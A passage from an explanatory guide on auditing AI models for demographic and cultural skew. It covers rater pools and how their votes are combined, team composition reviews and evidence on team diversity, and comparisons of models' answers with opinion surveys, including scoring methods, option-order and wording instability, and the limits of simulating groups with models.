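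Removing careless raters is sensible, but an auditor can measure its effect on the rater pool in the same way as the effect of filtering web pages. In DICES, the check removed 6 of 29 Black raters and none of the 22 Latino raters. It kept 79% of Black raters and 85% of raters overall, so the Black share of the pool fell to 94% of what it had been. With numbers this small, the difference could easily be due to chance.

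*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, by Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), contains 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people born in 75 countries held with 21 models in late 2023. The participants chose the subjects and rated the replies. Two subsets of the participants roughly matched the census populations of Britain and the United States.

The researchers used these subsets to simulate the effect of putting different people "in the seat of power". They drew a panel, gave everyone the model that the panel rated highest, and checked how well the rest of the population liked it. In the American sample, panels of men chose worse models for the population than representative panels of the same size did. Panels of 100 white people served the population as a whole slightly better than representative panels did, but left non-white people worse off. Smaller representative panels tended to pick worse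 models than larger ones.

No panel could have pleased everyone. When Americans saw replies from four models, they chose the most popular model's reply at most 45% of the time. All the participants were English-speaking online workers, so opinions worldwide probably vary more.

### Answers that raters never see

Even a varied group of raters can choose only among the answers they are shown, and AI models write most of those answers. Zhang and colleagues, who work mainly at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India and found that preferences varied widely within every country. Some people wanted answers that reflected religion and tradition, while others preferred secular ones. The 21 models they tested leaned almost entirely toward secular answers that stressed personal freedom, at least in English.

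If a person writes to a chatbot about a bereavement, some raters would prefer a reply that mentions faith. But if all four candidate replies are secular, those raters have to pick a secular one, and the reward model is trained to treat that reply as their preference. Averaged across models, four answers drawn independently from the same model included at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time. Asking a model to write four answers together "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%.

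The researchers used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so an auditor can see who disagreed about the same answers. PRISM does not allow this because only one person rated each conversation.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether more varied candidates help a model learn a minority's preferences. Training on ordinary candidates barely moved the models toward a chosen set of values. With varied candidates, the retrained models beat the originals in roughly 70–90% of comparisons. An AI judge replaced the human raters and also graded the results, so the experiment shows that the models learned from the training signal, but not that real people with those values would be satisfied.

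A rater review should record where the candidate answers came from. A company could recruit raters who perfectly represent the world's population and still learn little about people whose preferred answer was not among them.

### How much demographics explain

The best recent evidence suggests that demographic categories explain much less of the disagreement among labelers than individual differences do, though the exact share varies by task.

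*Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) reanalyses four datasets of offensive or hateful language. Its statistical model gives each rater a personal baseline, because some people are harsher than others. Without it, the harshness of a few raters can look like a trait of their group. If a dataset has eight raters over 60 and two of them mark nearly everything as offensive, the hundreds of ratings from those two will make older people seem easily offended.

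With a separate baseline for each rater, no rater characteristic had a clear effect by itself in either of two datasets, POPQUORN (262 raters) and Measuring Hate Speech (1,385 raters). An earlier analysis of POPQUORN without these baselines had found demographic differences. The new method deliberately shrinks small, uncertain effects toward zero, so it does not rule out modest ones.

Demographics did matter for particular kinds of text. In POPQUORN, hateful words changed older raters' judgements more than younger raters'. Raters' attitudes also had a strong influence across the four datasets, but the patterns varied so much between datasets that Maurer and colleagues warn against generalizing.

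*Beyond Demographics* (2025) found a similar pattern when predicting ratings. Models trained on a person's own ratings usually predicted that person's judgements better than models given only demographic details. Adding those details to the person's identifier did not improve predictions. On their own, the details seemed to help mainly when an unusual combination of traits revealed who the rater was. Earlier studies had mixed results, and at least one found the opposite.

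Sometimes groups hardly differ. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) asked 550 raters which of two actions was preferable in various situations and found consistent preferences across ages, genders and nationalities. But most of the raters lived in the United States or Britain, so the study was unlikely to detect wider cultural differences.

Raters' judgements can also differ with their expertise. Jha had two ordinary online workers and two screened experts judge each pair of answers. The two experts disagreed half the time. On the 2,885 pairs where the experts agreed with each other and so did the workers, the two groups gave different verdicts 23.6% of the time. With so few raters per group, some of those disagreements would occur even between two groups of experts.

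A rater's judgement can also vary from day to day and may depend on the conditions under which they rate, so *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes that audits look at those conditions.

Demographic quotas therefore help ensure that a whole group isn't missing, but they are a poor guide to what any member of the group thinks. An auditor also needs to ask about experience relevant to the task. In the joke example, that means asking whether a rater grew up with the accent, which a standard form about age, gender and ethnicity would not cover.

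### Alternatives to a majority vote

The simplest alternative is to train on the whole distribution of votes. The joke's label becomes 70% acceptable and 30% unacceptable, and the model can learn that people disagree about such jokes. This label is more informative than a single verdict, but a group that makes up 3% of raters still has only 3% of the influence.

A developer can instead give each group equal weight. In the example, 100% of one group and 0% of the other object, so the joke scores 50%. But small groups make the score unstable. If one of the three people with the accent changed their mind, the score would move by 17 percentage points.

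A more flexible method is to train a model that predicts each rater's judgement separately. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) describes several designs from earlier research:

- a separate model for every rater, with the predictions combined afterwards
- one model that predicts the whole list of raters' labels at once
- one shared model with a small separate output for each rater
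- one model that represents each rater as a set of numbers learned from that person's past ratings

The developer can estimate what particular raters would think of a text they never saw and decide later how to combine the estimates. One earlier study found that a few ratings per person could be enough for such estimates to beat a general model if the texts were highly controversial.

Someone still has to choose whose judgement counts. *Responsible Language Model Design for Complex Populations* (Fleisig, 2026) combines predictions of individual ratings with a prediction of which group a text targets. A developer could use these to let the targeted group decide, in which case the three raters with the accent in the example would prevail. That seems right for a slur, but it is less obviously right for criticism of a religion, where believers, former believers and outsiders may all have a stake,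 and believers may disagree among themselves.

Whether the choice of raters changes the final result depends on what the developer does with the ratings. Jha ranked six models by the experts' judgements and by the online workers' and got the same order, because most of the disagreements cancelled out. But Jha estimated that a ranking of 20 models would almost certainly change in at least one place. The choice of raters may matter more for uses that depend on each individual label, such as training a reward model, which Jha did not test.

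### When the rater is another model

Developers increasingly use AI models as raters because they are fast and cheap. An AI judge has no nationality or age, but an auditor can check which people it agrees with. Jha tested three judges, and all three agreed with the online workers more often than with the experts, by about 4 to 7 percentage points. A judge's reported rate of agreement with humans, such as 80%, therefore depends partly on which humans the developer hired.

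*AltRA-Test* (2026) proposes a test of whether an AI judge can replace a human rater without weakening the judgements that raters share. On the DICES conversations, four judges passed when compared with all the raters together: Google's Gemma-3-12B and Gemini-3.1-Pro, and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The researchers then repeated the test in each of 13 demographic groups, and only Gemma passed in all of them. The other three failed with the Latino raters. These failures are not independent findings, because they all rest on the same 22 people, but they would not have been visible in the comparison with all the raters together.

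### What a team composition review records

A team composition review examines what a team's members know, can check and have the power to change. A headcount by gender and ethnicity doesn't provide this information. There is no standard form, but the following items would cover the main points. The right-hand column applies them to the tax office's chatbot, with invented details.

| Item | What the reviewer records | Tax office example |
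|---|---|---|
| Roles | Who chose the data, wrote the raters' instructions and wrote the tests | One manager wrote all 300 test questions |
| Decision rights | Who makes each decision and who only gives advice | The helpline staff advise, and the head of digital services decides |
| Languages | Which languages members know well enough to check an answer | Nobody can check the Polish version |
| Lived experience | Relevant experience that members choose to mention | Two members have run a business, and none has filed a return from abroad |
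| Power to stop a release | Who can delay the launch, on what grounds, and whether anyone has done so | Only the head of digital services, who has never used the power |

The review should include contractors and the people who write test questions, because one person can shape a whole test, as one contributor did by supplying many of the questions in the SimpleQA benchmark. It should also compare official roles with what happened in practice. Meeting minutes showing that the helpline staff raised the same problem three times and nothing changed are more informative than the organization chart.

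Some researchers already publish a short record of this kind. NLPositionality, for example, reports that all its team members lived in the United States and knew about the harms of biased systems largely from research, not personal experience.

### An experiment on engineers and data

People often blame biased software on unrepresentative programmers or unrepresentative data. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) compared the two explanations in a randomized experiment with about 400 machine learning engineers. Most did the task as a graded assignment in a university bootcamp, and 60 were freelancers. Men made up 71% of the group, which was 52% East Asian, 28% white, 15% Indian and about 5% Black or Latino.

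Every engineer had to write a program that predicts people's scores on a mathematics test from the kind of facts in a job application. The programs then made predictions for 20,000 new people whose real scores the researchers knew. The researchers also submitted pairs of applicants who were identical except for gender, to see whether the prediction changed.

The researchers assigned the engineers at random to four groups:

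1. One group got training data with a realistic flaw: the people in it were not a representative sample.
2. Another got data without that flaw.
3. A third got the flawed data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased.
4. The last got the flawed data, the reminder and a plain-language guide to correcting for unrepresentative samples.

Within each group, the researchers also varied the rewards for good performance.

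Flawed data caused most of the bias. Better data reduced it, and about a third of the benefit came from engineers with better data working longer and responding more strongly to rewards. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic rather than less biased. The guide helped engineers who understood it, but most didn't follow it, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who got only the reminder.

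The researchers found no evidence that women, members of minorities, or engineers who showed less implicit bias on a psychological test about gender and careers wrote less biased programs. But engineers of the same gender, men in particular, tended to make similar errors, so averaging the predictions of a man and a woman gave better results than averaging those of two men.

If two equally accurate programs each have error variance *s*² and their errors have correlation *r*, the average of their predictions has error variance *s*²(1 + *r*)/2. Averaging therefore removes only 10% of the variance when the correlation is 0.8, but 30% when it is 0.4. (These correlations are invented.) A mixed team can outperform a uniform one even if no member is less biased than the rest.

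Press coverage blurred this distinction. VentureBeat's headline, *Columbia researchers find white men are the worst at reducing AI bias*, was about individual ability, but the article reported that individuals were more or less equally biased.

The experiment is limited evidence about real teams. About 20 participants were Black or Latino, too few to detect a moderate difference. More importantly, the researchers had already chosen the problem, the data and the measure of success. In a company, the team makes those choices, and a member's background may matter most there. Someone who has filed taxes from abroad may be the only person on a tax chatbot team to ask whether the test questions include taxpayers abroad, even if that experience doesn't improve their code.

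### Later evidence on team diversity

Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026) studied that earlier stage of development in *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness*. They asked 27 pairs of software students to decide which features to build for an AI system that approves loans. Eight of the proposed features promoted fair treatment, eight risked discrimination and eight were neutral. In 13 pairs, at least one student identified as LGBTQ.

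The 13 LGBTQ-diverse pairs firmly rejected more of the risky features than the other pairs (an average of 5.23, compared with 4.29) but gave top priority to fewer of the fair ones (1.69, compared with 2.21). In total, they averaged 6.92 good decisions out of a possible 16, compared with 6.50 for the others. The researchers judged the sample too small for a statistical test. A gap of 0.42 between two such small groups could easily be chance, so the result does not justify the paper's confident title.

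Other recent work relies on practitioners' accounts. *Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (2026) lists limited team diversity as one warning sign of a biased product, based on what practitioners described in a case study. *The role of team diversity in AI systems development* (2026) asks practitioners for an example of when diversity helped their team identify a bias. Questions like this can show how diversity might help, but they prompt people to recall successes, so they cannot show how often diverse teams miss problems or uniform teams find them.

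There is therefore only weak evidence that team diversity by itself makes an AI product less biased. The evidence for correlated errors is stronger because it comes from a randomized experiment, but that experiment involved only one task, and its participants worked separately.

### What the NIST framework and the EU AI Act ask for

The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US standards agency NIST published in 2023, calls for a team with diverse demographics, disciplines, experience and expertise to inform decisions about AI risks throughout a system's life. Under the framework, organizations should also document who helped define a system's context, make responsibilities clear, and put someone in charge of switching off a system that doesn't work as intended. These points overlap with much of a team composition review, but the framework is voluntary. In July 2025 the White House's AI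 Action Plan recommended that NIST remove the framework's references to diversity, equity and inclusion.

Article 95 of the European Union's AI Act directs the EU's AI Office and member states to encourage voluntary codes of conduct, which can cover inclusive and diverse development teams. Although the Act is binding, a company can ignore such a code without breaking the law.

The Act's mandatory rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, concern the data. Once they apply, providers will have to manage how they collect and label data, and examine it for biases that could harm people or lead to discrimination. The Act does not set quotas for raters or require them to come from the groups a system affects. A provider could comply with a team whose members all share the same background, if its data and documentation met the requirements.

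### Objections to reviewing people

Critics of these reviews point out that identity doesn't guarantee a viewpoint, and the evidence supports them. Cowgill and colleagues found no less bias in code written by women or minority engineers, and Maurer and colleagues found that demographic traits alone explained little. An auditor should not infer anyone's opinions from their background, but background can still be relevant. A team in which nobody has lived abroad may not think of certain questions, even if most people who have lived abroad wouldn't think of them either. Recruiting several people with relevant experience makes it more likely that someone will.

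It is also unfair to expect one colleague to speak for a whole group. Santy and colleagues warn that members of marginalized groups can become tokens when there are few participants. A team can reduce this risk by using a member's experience to form questions, then taking those questions to more users. If an engineer who once lived in Spain suspects that the chatbot confuses foreign pensions with wages, the next step is to test it on many such cases, not to ask the engineer how expatriates feel. Teams can also recruit affected people from outside to look for failures.

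Privacy is a harder problem. EU data protection law restricts the use of information about ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, and employees may reasonably fear what a manager would do with it. In a team of six, even an anonymous table can identify someone. Magalhães and colleagues collected such details only after the task, on optional forms without names, which they shuffled before analysis. As a result, they could not balance the pairs in advance or ask follow-up questions. A company can often avoid the problem by recording what the team can do, such as check an answer in Polish, without asking why a member can do it.

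The last objection is that including varied people changes little if they have no authority. A company could hire a varied staff and thousands of varied raters, then let the same few executives make every decision. Kirk and colleagues make a similar point about raters, arguing that effective participation requires "being asked and being heard", and that the people who supply ratings rarely share in the profits. This is a good reason to record who makes decisions and who can stop a release, and to keep a log of objections. The log would state who raised each objection, who decided what to do and what changed in the product. If objections from one group of staff or raters almost never lead to a change, the company has consulted those people without giving them much influence.

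## Comparing a model's answers with opinion surveys

Pollsters have asked representative samples thousands of questions about politics, religion and family life, and many publish the answers by group. An auditor can put the same questions to a model and see which group's answers are closest to the model's. This tests the finished model, so the auditor doesn't need the developer's records of training text or raters.

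*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) set out the method that many later studies adapted. Its dataset, OpinionQA, contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls of the American Trends Panel, the Pew Research Center's standing panel of US adults. The questions cover topics including guns, privacy, health and personal relationships.

### From a survey question to a score

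1. Give the model the question with lettered options, in the pollster's order, and name no group. The answer then reflects the model's default.
2. Read the probability that the model assigns to each letter. Before a model writes a word, it gives every possible next word a probability, and some developers let outsiders see the highest of these. Rescale the letters' probabilities so that they add up to 100%. Leave out the "Refused" option and compare refusals separately.
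3. Work out what share of each human group chose each option, using the pollster's weights to correct for imbalances in the sample.
4. Score how closely the model's shares match the group's, and average the scores over all the questions.

The score uses the *Wasserstein distance*, the least movement that turns one set of shares into another. Moving 10% of the answers by two options costs 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. This measure respects the order of the options. If everyone in a group answered "a great deal", a model that always chose "a fair amount" would be closer to them than one that always chose "not at all". On a question with *N* options, the distance *W* is at most *N* − 1, which happens when every answer has to move from one end of the scale to the other. The formula is therefore:

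score = average over questions of [1 − *W*/(*N* − 1)]

Suppose a question has four ordered options, and 40% of people choose the first, 30% the second, 20% the third and 10% the last. One model reverses these shares. Turning the people's answers into the model's means moving 30% of them three steps and 10% one step, so *W* is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1, and the score is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. Another model always gives the most common answer. Matching it means moving 30% of the answers one step, 20% two steps and 10% three steps, which also comes to 1, so this model scores 0.67 too.

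| Model's answers to the four options | Score |
|---|---|
| 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% (same as people) | 1.00 |
| 25% each (random choice) | 0.83 |
| Always the second option | 0.73 |
| Always the first option (the most common) | 0.67 |
| 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% (reversed) | 0.67 |
| Always the last option | 0.33 |

Of the two models that score 0.67, one reverses the balance of opinion, and the other identifies the most popular view but assigns no share to the answers that the remaining 60% of people chose. Both score worse than a model that picks at random. An auditor who sees only the score cannot tell these cases apart, so the report should also include the share for each answer.

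The score also treats each question separately. Suppose half of a population supports both gun control and higher taxes, and the other half supports neither. A model that supported each policy half the time, independently, would score a perfect 1 on both questions, yet half of its pairs of answers would support one policy but not the other, which nobody in the population does. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) therefore also compares how answers to different questions correlate.

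### What OpinionQA found in 2023

Santurkar and colleagues compared the answers of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all now obsolete, with those of the US public and 60 groups within it. Each group was closer to the public as a whole than any model was. Most models matched the public about as well as Democrats match Republicans on climate change.

Post-training on human feedback changed which groups the models matched best. The table compares an OpenAI base model with a later OpenAI model trained on human feedback.

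| Group | davinci (base model) | text-davinci-003 (after human feedback) |
|---|---|---|
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |

The later model scored lower with all four groups, but its scores fell less with rich people and liberals. The overall drop is probably related to how concentrated its answers were. It typically put more than 99% of the probability on a single option, as the fourth model in the worked example does, and its approval rating for Joe Biden was above 99%. Real liberals disagree with one another far more than that. On religion, however, its answers were closest to conservatives'.

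Some groups' opinions matched every model's answers poorly, including those of people aged 65 or over, widowed people, Mormons and people who often attend religious services. OpenAI had reported that almost none of the raters for an earlier model were 65 or over, which fits the poor match for that age group. Santurkar and colleagues did not claim that the choice of raters was the cause, because information about the commercial models' raters was not public.

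They also tried steering the models toward the views of 22 groups on 500 contentious questions. They conveyed the group in three ways (an answer to an earlier survey question, a biographical sentence, and an instruction to pretend) and counted whichever worked best on each question. Even with this generous scoring, the improvements were modest. Most groups improved by a similar amount, so the gaps between them remained.

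### From American groups to whole countries

OpinionQA covers only the United States. GlobalOpinionQA, which Durmus and others released in 2023, combines questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey, a long-running study of values in many countries. It has around 2,300 questions and covers 60 national populations, according to *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023).

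Researchers have used the World Values Survey more than any other source for comparisons between countries. *Mind the Gap* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that placed models' values close to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) reports that GPT-5 had the highest average match of the models tested, at 0.86, but every model's match varied significantly between countries.

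A model can be fluent in a language without its answers matching the values of the people who speak it. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, compared models' answers with survey answers in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. Among Google's Gemma models, those that handled a language better also matched its speakers' values better. The researchers found no consistent relationship among OpenAI's models or the open OLMo models.

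The World Values Survey's questions and results have been public for decades, so a model may have learned them in training, along with papers about how models score on them. Asking how a country's values have changed is one way to test for more than memorized averages. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) compares four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, with surveys of 40 countries over several waves. The models were better at placing countries than at tracking how the countries' values had changed. A model can therefore do well on one year's survey while giving an outdated or generic account of a society.

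### Newer models in Europe and Asia

A national average hides the differences among a country's people. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) compared the answers of ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4, with those of 50,116 individuals who took the European Social Survey in 2023 and 2024, in 29 European countries and Israel. Each model answered every question 20 times in English, and they used its most frequent answer. To measure agreement, they divided the gap between that answer and a person's answer by the number of options, then subtracted the result from 1.

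People who were richer, better educated, less religious or in white-collar jobs matched the models better. Muslims had the lowest match of any group, 0.035 below the average and about 0.05 below Protestants. On a scale from 0 to 10, a gap of 0.05 is about half a point per question. Countries differed more than these groups did. Sweden had the best match and Bulgaria the worst, with a gap of 0.09 between them. Reweighting each country to the same mix of ages, incomes, religions and other characteristics barely reduced the differences between countries.

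Other results fit less well with the idea of a rich, urban default. The models' answers matched those of people on farms or in the countryside better than those of people in big cities, although the quality filter that Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt favoured urban writing. The effect of age depended on the model. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 earlier models were closer to younger people and to richer people, but it compared the models with only 100 people.

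Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest overall score in the European study, 0.745, and Mistral Large came second. Both tended to answer at the midpoint of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 10, an answer of 5 is never more than five points from anyone's, so under this formula it cannot score below 0.55, while an answer of 0 or 10 can score as low as 0.09. A high score may therefore mean that a model gives neutral answers. Wightman and colleagues checked whether this tendency explained the differences between groups and concluded that it could contribute but did not explain the main ones.

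They also dropped eight questions because at least one model never answered them. Most of these were about controversial topics or particular institutions, so the scores may miss some of the subjects on which groups disagree most.

In a March 2026 paper on religion, Shankar and colleagues compared answers from five model families with Pew surveys from 12 countries and territories, including India, Sri Lanka, Indonesia, Thailand and Japan. GPT-4o mini's OpinionQA score fell from 95.2% on non-religious questions to about 90.2% on questions that mentioned religion. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell from 94.6% to about 89.9%.

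The researchers conclude that models consistently fail to represent religious views, but the evidence is mixed. Two other measures of the distance between model and human answers barely changed, and for Gemini both improved slightly on the religious questions. When the researchers split the non-religious questions into three types, each model did slightly worse on one of those types than on religion.

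Such scores can easily mislead. A small Llama model has a score of 0.95 for Taiwan, which on its own suggests that it matches Taiwanese opinion almost perfectly. But its Hellinger distance is 0.86, on a measure where 0 means identical answers and 1 means no overlap. The two figures almost certainly describe different questions, because a Hellinger distance of 0.86 implies that at least 74% of the answers must move by at least one option to match the survey, which would cap the score on a four-option question at about 0.75. The 0.95 probably comes from the non-religious questions and the 0.86 from the religious ones.

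Asking in the local language partly helped. In Sri Lanka, switching from English to Sinhala cut one distance measure for a Gemma model from 0.47 to 0.32, but the Hellinger distance fell only from 0.49 to 0.47.

### Option order and evenly divided groups

A model may favour an option because of its letter rather than its content. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a US census survey on topics such as sex, health insurance and income. All the models had a substantial bias toward whichever answer was labelled A. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, could appear to represent mostly women or mostly men, depending on the order of the options in the question about sex.

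The standard remedy is to ask each question with the options in many different orders and average the results. When the researchers did this, the base models' answers were almost evenly split on every question, including whether the person had given birth in the past year, to which most people answer no. Post-trained models' answers varied more, but even GPT-4's were closer to the census results than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

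This matters for audits because a model that answers almost at random will seem to represent whichever group is most evenly divided. In the worked example, a random model scored 0.83 with a group that split 40, 30, 20 and 10%. It would score only 0.64 with a more united group that split 70, 20, 8 and 2%.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same pattern with the opinion questions from OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, so it is not limited to census questions, which may be a strange test of a model's default because a model has no sex or health insurance. The OpinionQA groups that base models matched best (people on lower incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics) had the most evenly divided answers. People over 65 had the least evenly divided answers of any age group, and widowed people had the least evenly divided answers of any marital status. Their low scores could therefore mean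 that they agree with one another more than other groups do, not that the models neglect them in particular.

### Forced choices and unstable scores

Most people who use a chatbot never give it a multiple-choice survey. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested how much this format affects a model's answers. They used the Political Compass Test, an online quiz of 62 propositions with no neutral option. Of 12 earlier papers that had given models this quiz, 10 used prompts meant to force a choice.

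Without such a prompt, all ten models tested often failed to pick an option, and four never did. In a sample of these replies, 63% gave arguments for both sides. If a model usually lays out both sides, that is its default, rather than the answer it gives only when forced to choose.

The forced answers also depended on trivial changes in wording. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when the prompt asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". Across ten paraphrases, its place on the compass moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. When the researchers asked for a piece of writing, such as a blog post that took a clear stance, GPT-3.5 reversed its position on 19 of the 62 propositions and a Mistral model on 23, always from agreement to disagreement.

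Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found similar instability in comparisons between countries. They gave five leading models of the time 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, varying the direction of the scale and whether the model had to answer with a number or in words. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in their data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model could therefore seem to move from one country's values to another's because the auditor had reversed the scale.

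Khan and colleagues also re-examined a claim that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. The original study made the model choose between saving people in one country and people in another. When Khan and colleagues instead offered a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, GPT-4o chose that option for every pair of countries. When they removed the option, a ranking of countries appeared. The forced ranking could still matter in a product that has to rank people, but it is poor evidence of how the model answers when it can decline to choose.

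### How far the criticism reaches

Defenders of survey comparisons have some good replies. Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with other prompts and option orders and report that their results held. The two models that Röttger and colleagues tested changed position on the political compass, but both stayed in its left-libertarian quarter under all ten paraphrases. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends forced-choice tests by citing evidence that models lean in the same direction across different political questionnaires. People's answers also change with the wording of a question, though Röttger and colleagues judge that the effect is far larger in models.

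Newer models may be steadier, but this varies by model. When Wightman and colleagues repeated the same question, Claude Opus 4.6 departed from its usual answer about 5% of the time and DeepSeek V4 about 25%. They read answers from the models' text, which avoids the bias toward the letter A. But they kept each scale in its original direction, so their study doesn't show how much reversing the scale would change the models' answers.

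The general direction of a skew is more trustworthy than its size. Post-trained models have come out closer to richer people in American and European surveys, with different formulas and several generations of models. A claim that a model is nearer to Danes than to Swedes, or that a new version improved by 0.02, needs much stronger support. An audit can provide some of it with the following controls:

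- **Option order.** Ask each question with the options in several orders, reverse every scale, and average the results.
- **Wording.** Use about ten paraphrases of each question and report the range of scores as well as the average.
- **Freedom to decline.** Run the questions with and without a neutral option, and count refusals and two-sided answers as results.
- **Baselines.** Score a random answer, a constant midpoint and the most common human answer alongside the model. Score human groups against one another too, so that readers can tell what a gap of 0.05 means.
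- **More than one measure.** Publish the answer shares and the direction of each difference, and calculate a second distance on the same questions.
- **Realistic tasks.** Repeat some questions in the form users would meet them, such as a request for advice or a speech. Software can sort the replies into agreement and disagreement, but people should check a sample, as Röttger and colleagues did.
- **A plan written in advance.** Khan and colleagues recommend registering the questions and methods before the test, because an auditor who tries enough formats can find support for almost any conclusion.

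Röttger and colleagues also advise auditors to make local claims, such as "this model favours lower taxes when it drafts speeches", rather than general claims about what a model believes. Even a reliable match between a model's answers and a population's survey responses doesn't show whether the model ought to match that population.

### Why a model cannot answer for a group

Surveys are expensive, and small groups are hard to reach. One alternative is to tell a model to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a widowed Mormon. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) argued for this method, which they call *silicon sampling*. They argued that GPT-3 contained many biases rather than one, each tied to a kind of person, and that a suitable description could bring out the right one.

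Their method is a form of reweighting. The mix of people on the internet doesn't match the American population, so a model's overall prediction of how Americans vote will be off. To correct for this, a researcher can take a representative list of real people, ask the model to answer as each of them, and add up the results. This works only if the model accurately predicts how each kind of person votes.

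In one test, Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of real survey participants and asked for four words describing Democrats or Republicans. They showed these lists and the participants' own to 2,873 people, who judged that 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's were written by humans. This is good evidence that GPT-3's lists were plausible, but they could be plausible and still be stereotypes. The study also covered only American party politics, a subject with an enormous amount of text written about it.

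*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) describes a test of whether a model's answers resemble a group's self-description or a stereotype of it. The researchers recruited 3,200 people across 16 identities. Some answered questions as themselves, while others answered as they imagined a member of a different group would. The researchers then told four models from 2023 to adopt each identity and checked which set of human answers the models' answers resembled.

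For several groups, the models sounded more like outsiders imitating the group than like its members. When asked what it is like to have a given identity in America, this was true in 18 of 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision and 16 of 24 for non-binary people. GPT-4, asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, wrote about not being able to see the crowds at the border. Wang and colleagues suggest that writers seldom state their identity, so text that names a group is often written by someone outside it. The same was true in 23 of 24 comparisons for white people, perhaps because white Americans rarely mention being white. The effect nearly disappeared when the models judged whether a message was offensive.

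The models also understated the variety of opinion within groups. Across 100 replies, the two GPT models tended to cover only three of five possible positions, and people's answers were more varied on almost every measure. Models wrote repeatedly that non-binary people have their pronouns ignored, but the non-binary participants pointed out that they do not all use the same pronouns. Increasing the randomness of GPT-4's output produced gibberish before its answers became as varied as people's. Using a name typical of a group instead of a label such as "Black man" brought the models' answers for Black men and women closer to what they said themselves in most cases, but differences remained.

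Instructions to speak as a group member can also have too little effect or too much. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) reports that replacing a person's entire demographic description moved a model's answers by less than 2% of their error. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models portrayed all countries as similar to one another and near the middle of the scale. By contrast, *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) found that three post-trained models portrayed the differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans as roughly twice their real size. The corresponding base models shrank those differences to about 70% of their real size.

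Grief-Albert and colleagues think much of the disagreement in this field comes from mixing up two tasks. A model can write answers as individual members of a group, or it can estimate what percentage of the group would choose each option. In their test on 59 economic questions, base models were better at the first task and post-trained models were generally better at the second. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the best estimates of the models they tried.

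Models are now quite good at such estimates. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 to predict how groups in European surveys would differ from their national averages. On 382 real differences, the models got the direction right about 79–83% of the time, counting a prediction of no difference as half right. A conventional statistical model based on demographics was right 77% of the time. Such predictions could help an auditor choose survey questions or try out a questionnaire before paying for respondents.

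A model's estimates of a group's opinions still cannot replace the survey in a perspective audit, because the reasoning would be circular. To find out whether a model misunderstands widowed Mormons, an auditor needs to know what widowed Mormons think, and the model's own estimate would contain the same errors. The two Claude models predicted no difference in 14–20% of cases where a real one existed, and those are the cases an audit is meant to find. Researchers could measure these errors only because someone had already surveyed the people concerned, so nobody can tell how accurate the estimates are for a group that no pollster has reached.

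Asking members of a group also lets them reject the question. They can say that none of the options fits, or that the survey has missed what matters most to them, as the non-binary participants did when they described pronouns as more complicated than the usual account suggests.

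## Prompts that name no group

People ask chatbots when the tax year ends or where to go on holiday, or request a bedtime story about a bear, and the chatbot fills in a country, a city or the pronoun "he" that the prompt didn't specify. An auditor can send hundreds of such prompts and count how often each country, city or pronoun appears.

### How the test works

1. Write prompts whose answers depend on a place or a kind of person, and remove every clue about which one.
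2. Send them without a system prompt or earlier conversation, and collect many replies, because the same prompt can produce different ones. This is harder with image systems that rewrite the user's prompt out of sight.
3. Record whom or where each reply assumes. Replies that list several countries, ask where the user lives or commit to nothing need categories of their own.
4. Compare each group's share of the replies with an *expected share*, the share it would have if the model favoured nobody.
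5. Repeat the prompts with the group named.

The last step shows whether a model lacks a fact or has a skewed default. A model that gives the right Australian date only when the prompt mentions Australia has the fact but doesn't use it by default.

### Knowing a fact and choosing it

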